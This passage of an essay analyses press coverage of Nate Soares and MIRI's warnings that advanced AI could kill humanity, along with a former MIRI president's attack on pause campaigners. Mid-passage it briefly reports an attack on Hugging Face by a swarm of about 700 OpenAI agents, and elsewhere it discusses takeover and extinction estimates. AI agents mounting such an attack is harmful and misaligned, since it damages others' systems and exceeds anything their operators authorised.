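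The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organization, used both kinds of introduction at once. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the host calls Soares "one of the world's leading AI doomers" and then says listeners may be surprised at how many prominent people think he is worth hearing. He also asks what it's like to live in the shadow of these ideas. Interviewers ask Soares this question about as often as they ask Yudkowsky about his childhood. News stories use the pension for the same purpose, as a personal detail that anyone can understand and that shows he means what he says.

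Yudkowsky has become less prominent in some of this coverage. Gioino mentions him once, as MIRI's cofounder and Soares's co-author. TV3.lt garbles the credit so badly that the book appears to be by an unnamed woman. But Wilkins, the writer most hostile to Soares, calls him Yudkowsky's "right-hand man" in an article that dismisses his warnings as "a schtick". The phrase makes Soares sound like a follower, though he ran MIRI for eight years.

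Wilkins complains that the routine is starting to "play on a loop", but Futurism had contributed to the repetition with its own earlier article about Soares's pension, which Wilkins links to.

### After the chief executives called for a slower pace

In March 2026 a Canadian podcast still presented Soares as someone events had left behind. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes the open letters and warnings of 2023, says that people then began using AI to plan their children's birthday parties, and adds that Soares "didn't move on".

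In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace its most advanced work. Some journalists then presented Soares as following their lead. TV3.lt wrote that he was repeating technology leaders' calls to slow down, and Slovenske novice wrote that he was joining them. But MIRI had already made a worldwide halt its goal in January 2024. The coverage also obscured a disagreement, since the chief executives wanted to build more powerful AI at a safer speed, while Soares told Thompson that governments should stop the training of general-purpose systems and keep narrower projects, such as cancer research and self-driving cars. Still, by 2026 a Slovenian tabloid was treating MIRI's view as the industry's own, whereas in 2023 the White House press corps had laughed at a question based on it.

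Gioino calls Soares "one of the best-known names in AI safety". She connects his wider audience with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who wrote on leaving Anthropic that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Soares told Thompson that Coxon had contacted him a day or two before resigning. He had advised Coxon to consider organizing his coworkers instead, and was "super glad" that Coxon ignored him. He also said that the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents gave him hope, because the public had seen part of his argument come true without lasting harm, as far as anyone knew.

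Other articles cited Soares's estimate alongside those of respected AI researchers. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* compares it with those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at around 10 percent, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put it above 10 percent. The comparison makes Soares look about five times as pessimistic as Hinton, a Nobel laureate, which is a large gap but not enough to make his view seem unreasonable. The numbers are less comparable than they look, however. NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years* quotes Hinton giving a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking over, which is not the same as killing everyone, and calling it "just a wild guess".

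NDTV ran that article in its "offbeat" section, and 24/7 Wall St. illustrated Tiarsmith's with a picture from a *Terminator* film. Staff at the institute had told Kaste in 2011 that they hated people quoting *The Terminator*. Editors seem to have taken the danger seriously but treated a man who acts on it as odd. This is a little unfair to Soares, since someone who said that AI would probably kill everyone but still saved diligently would be criticized for not acting on that belief.

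The descriptions of MIRI itself were out of date. Gioino calls it a nonprofit that "has spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as intended". The second IBTimes UK article is more accurate, saying that MIRI opposes building ever more powerful systems until someone solves alignment. Mint's later article introduces MIRI through "AI doomerism", which it defines as the belief that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. By that definition, Hinton and the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are also doomers. Neither Gioino nor IBTimes UK says who funds MIRI.

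### A former president's objection

Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009 to 2012, attacked the campaign for a pause in an August 2026 interview with Shapira, but he considered the danger real. He put the chance of doom below 10 percent by 2027 and in the tens of percent by 2050, and said he had long spread it fairly evenly across the century. He distinguished sudden extinction from a future in which people survive but no longer make any decisions that matter. He expected the second by default, though he thought China might be able to resist it.

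Vassar said he had only a "soft stance" against the idea of a pause but a hard one against the people asking governments for it, whom he called bad people. He claimed they know their behaviour makes survival less likely and turn to politics out of "weakness and cowardice". He was talking about PauseAI, the protest movement Shapira belongs to, but MIRI wants much the same policy.

The claim is about what other people secretly believe, so it's hard to test. Shapira, who was sitting in front of him, was a likely counterexample. Soares's advice to Coxon, to stay and organize, would be strange coming from someone who thought organizing was useless. Vassar's closeness to the institute's early leaders makes him interesting to a reporter but doesn't give him access to their private thoughts. Lisa Thiergart's 2024 dissent is more useful as criticism from inside MIRI, because others can check her claim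 that technical evidence persuades officials better than philosophy does.
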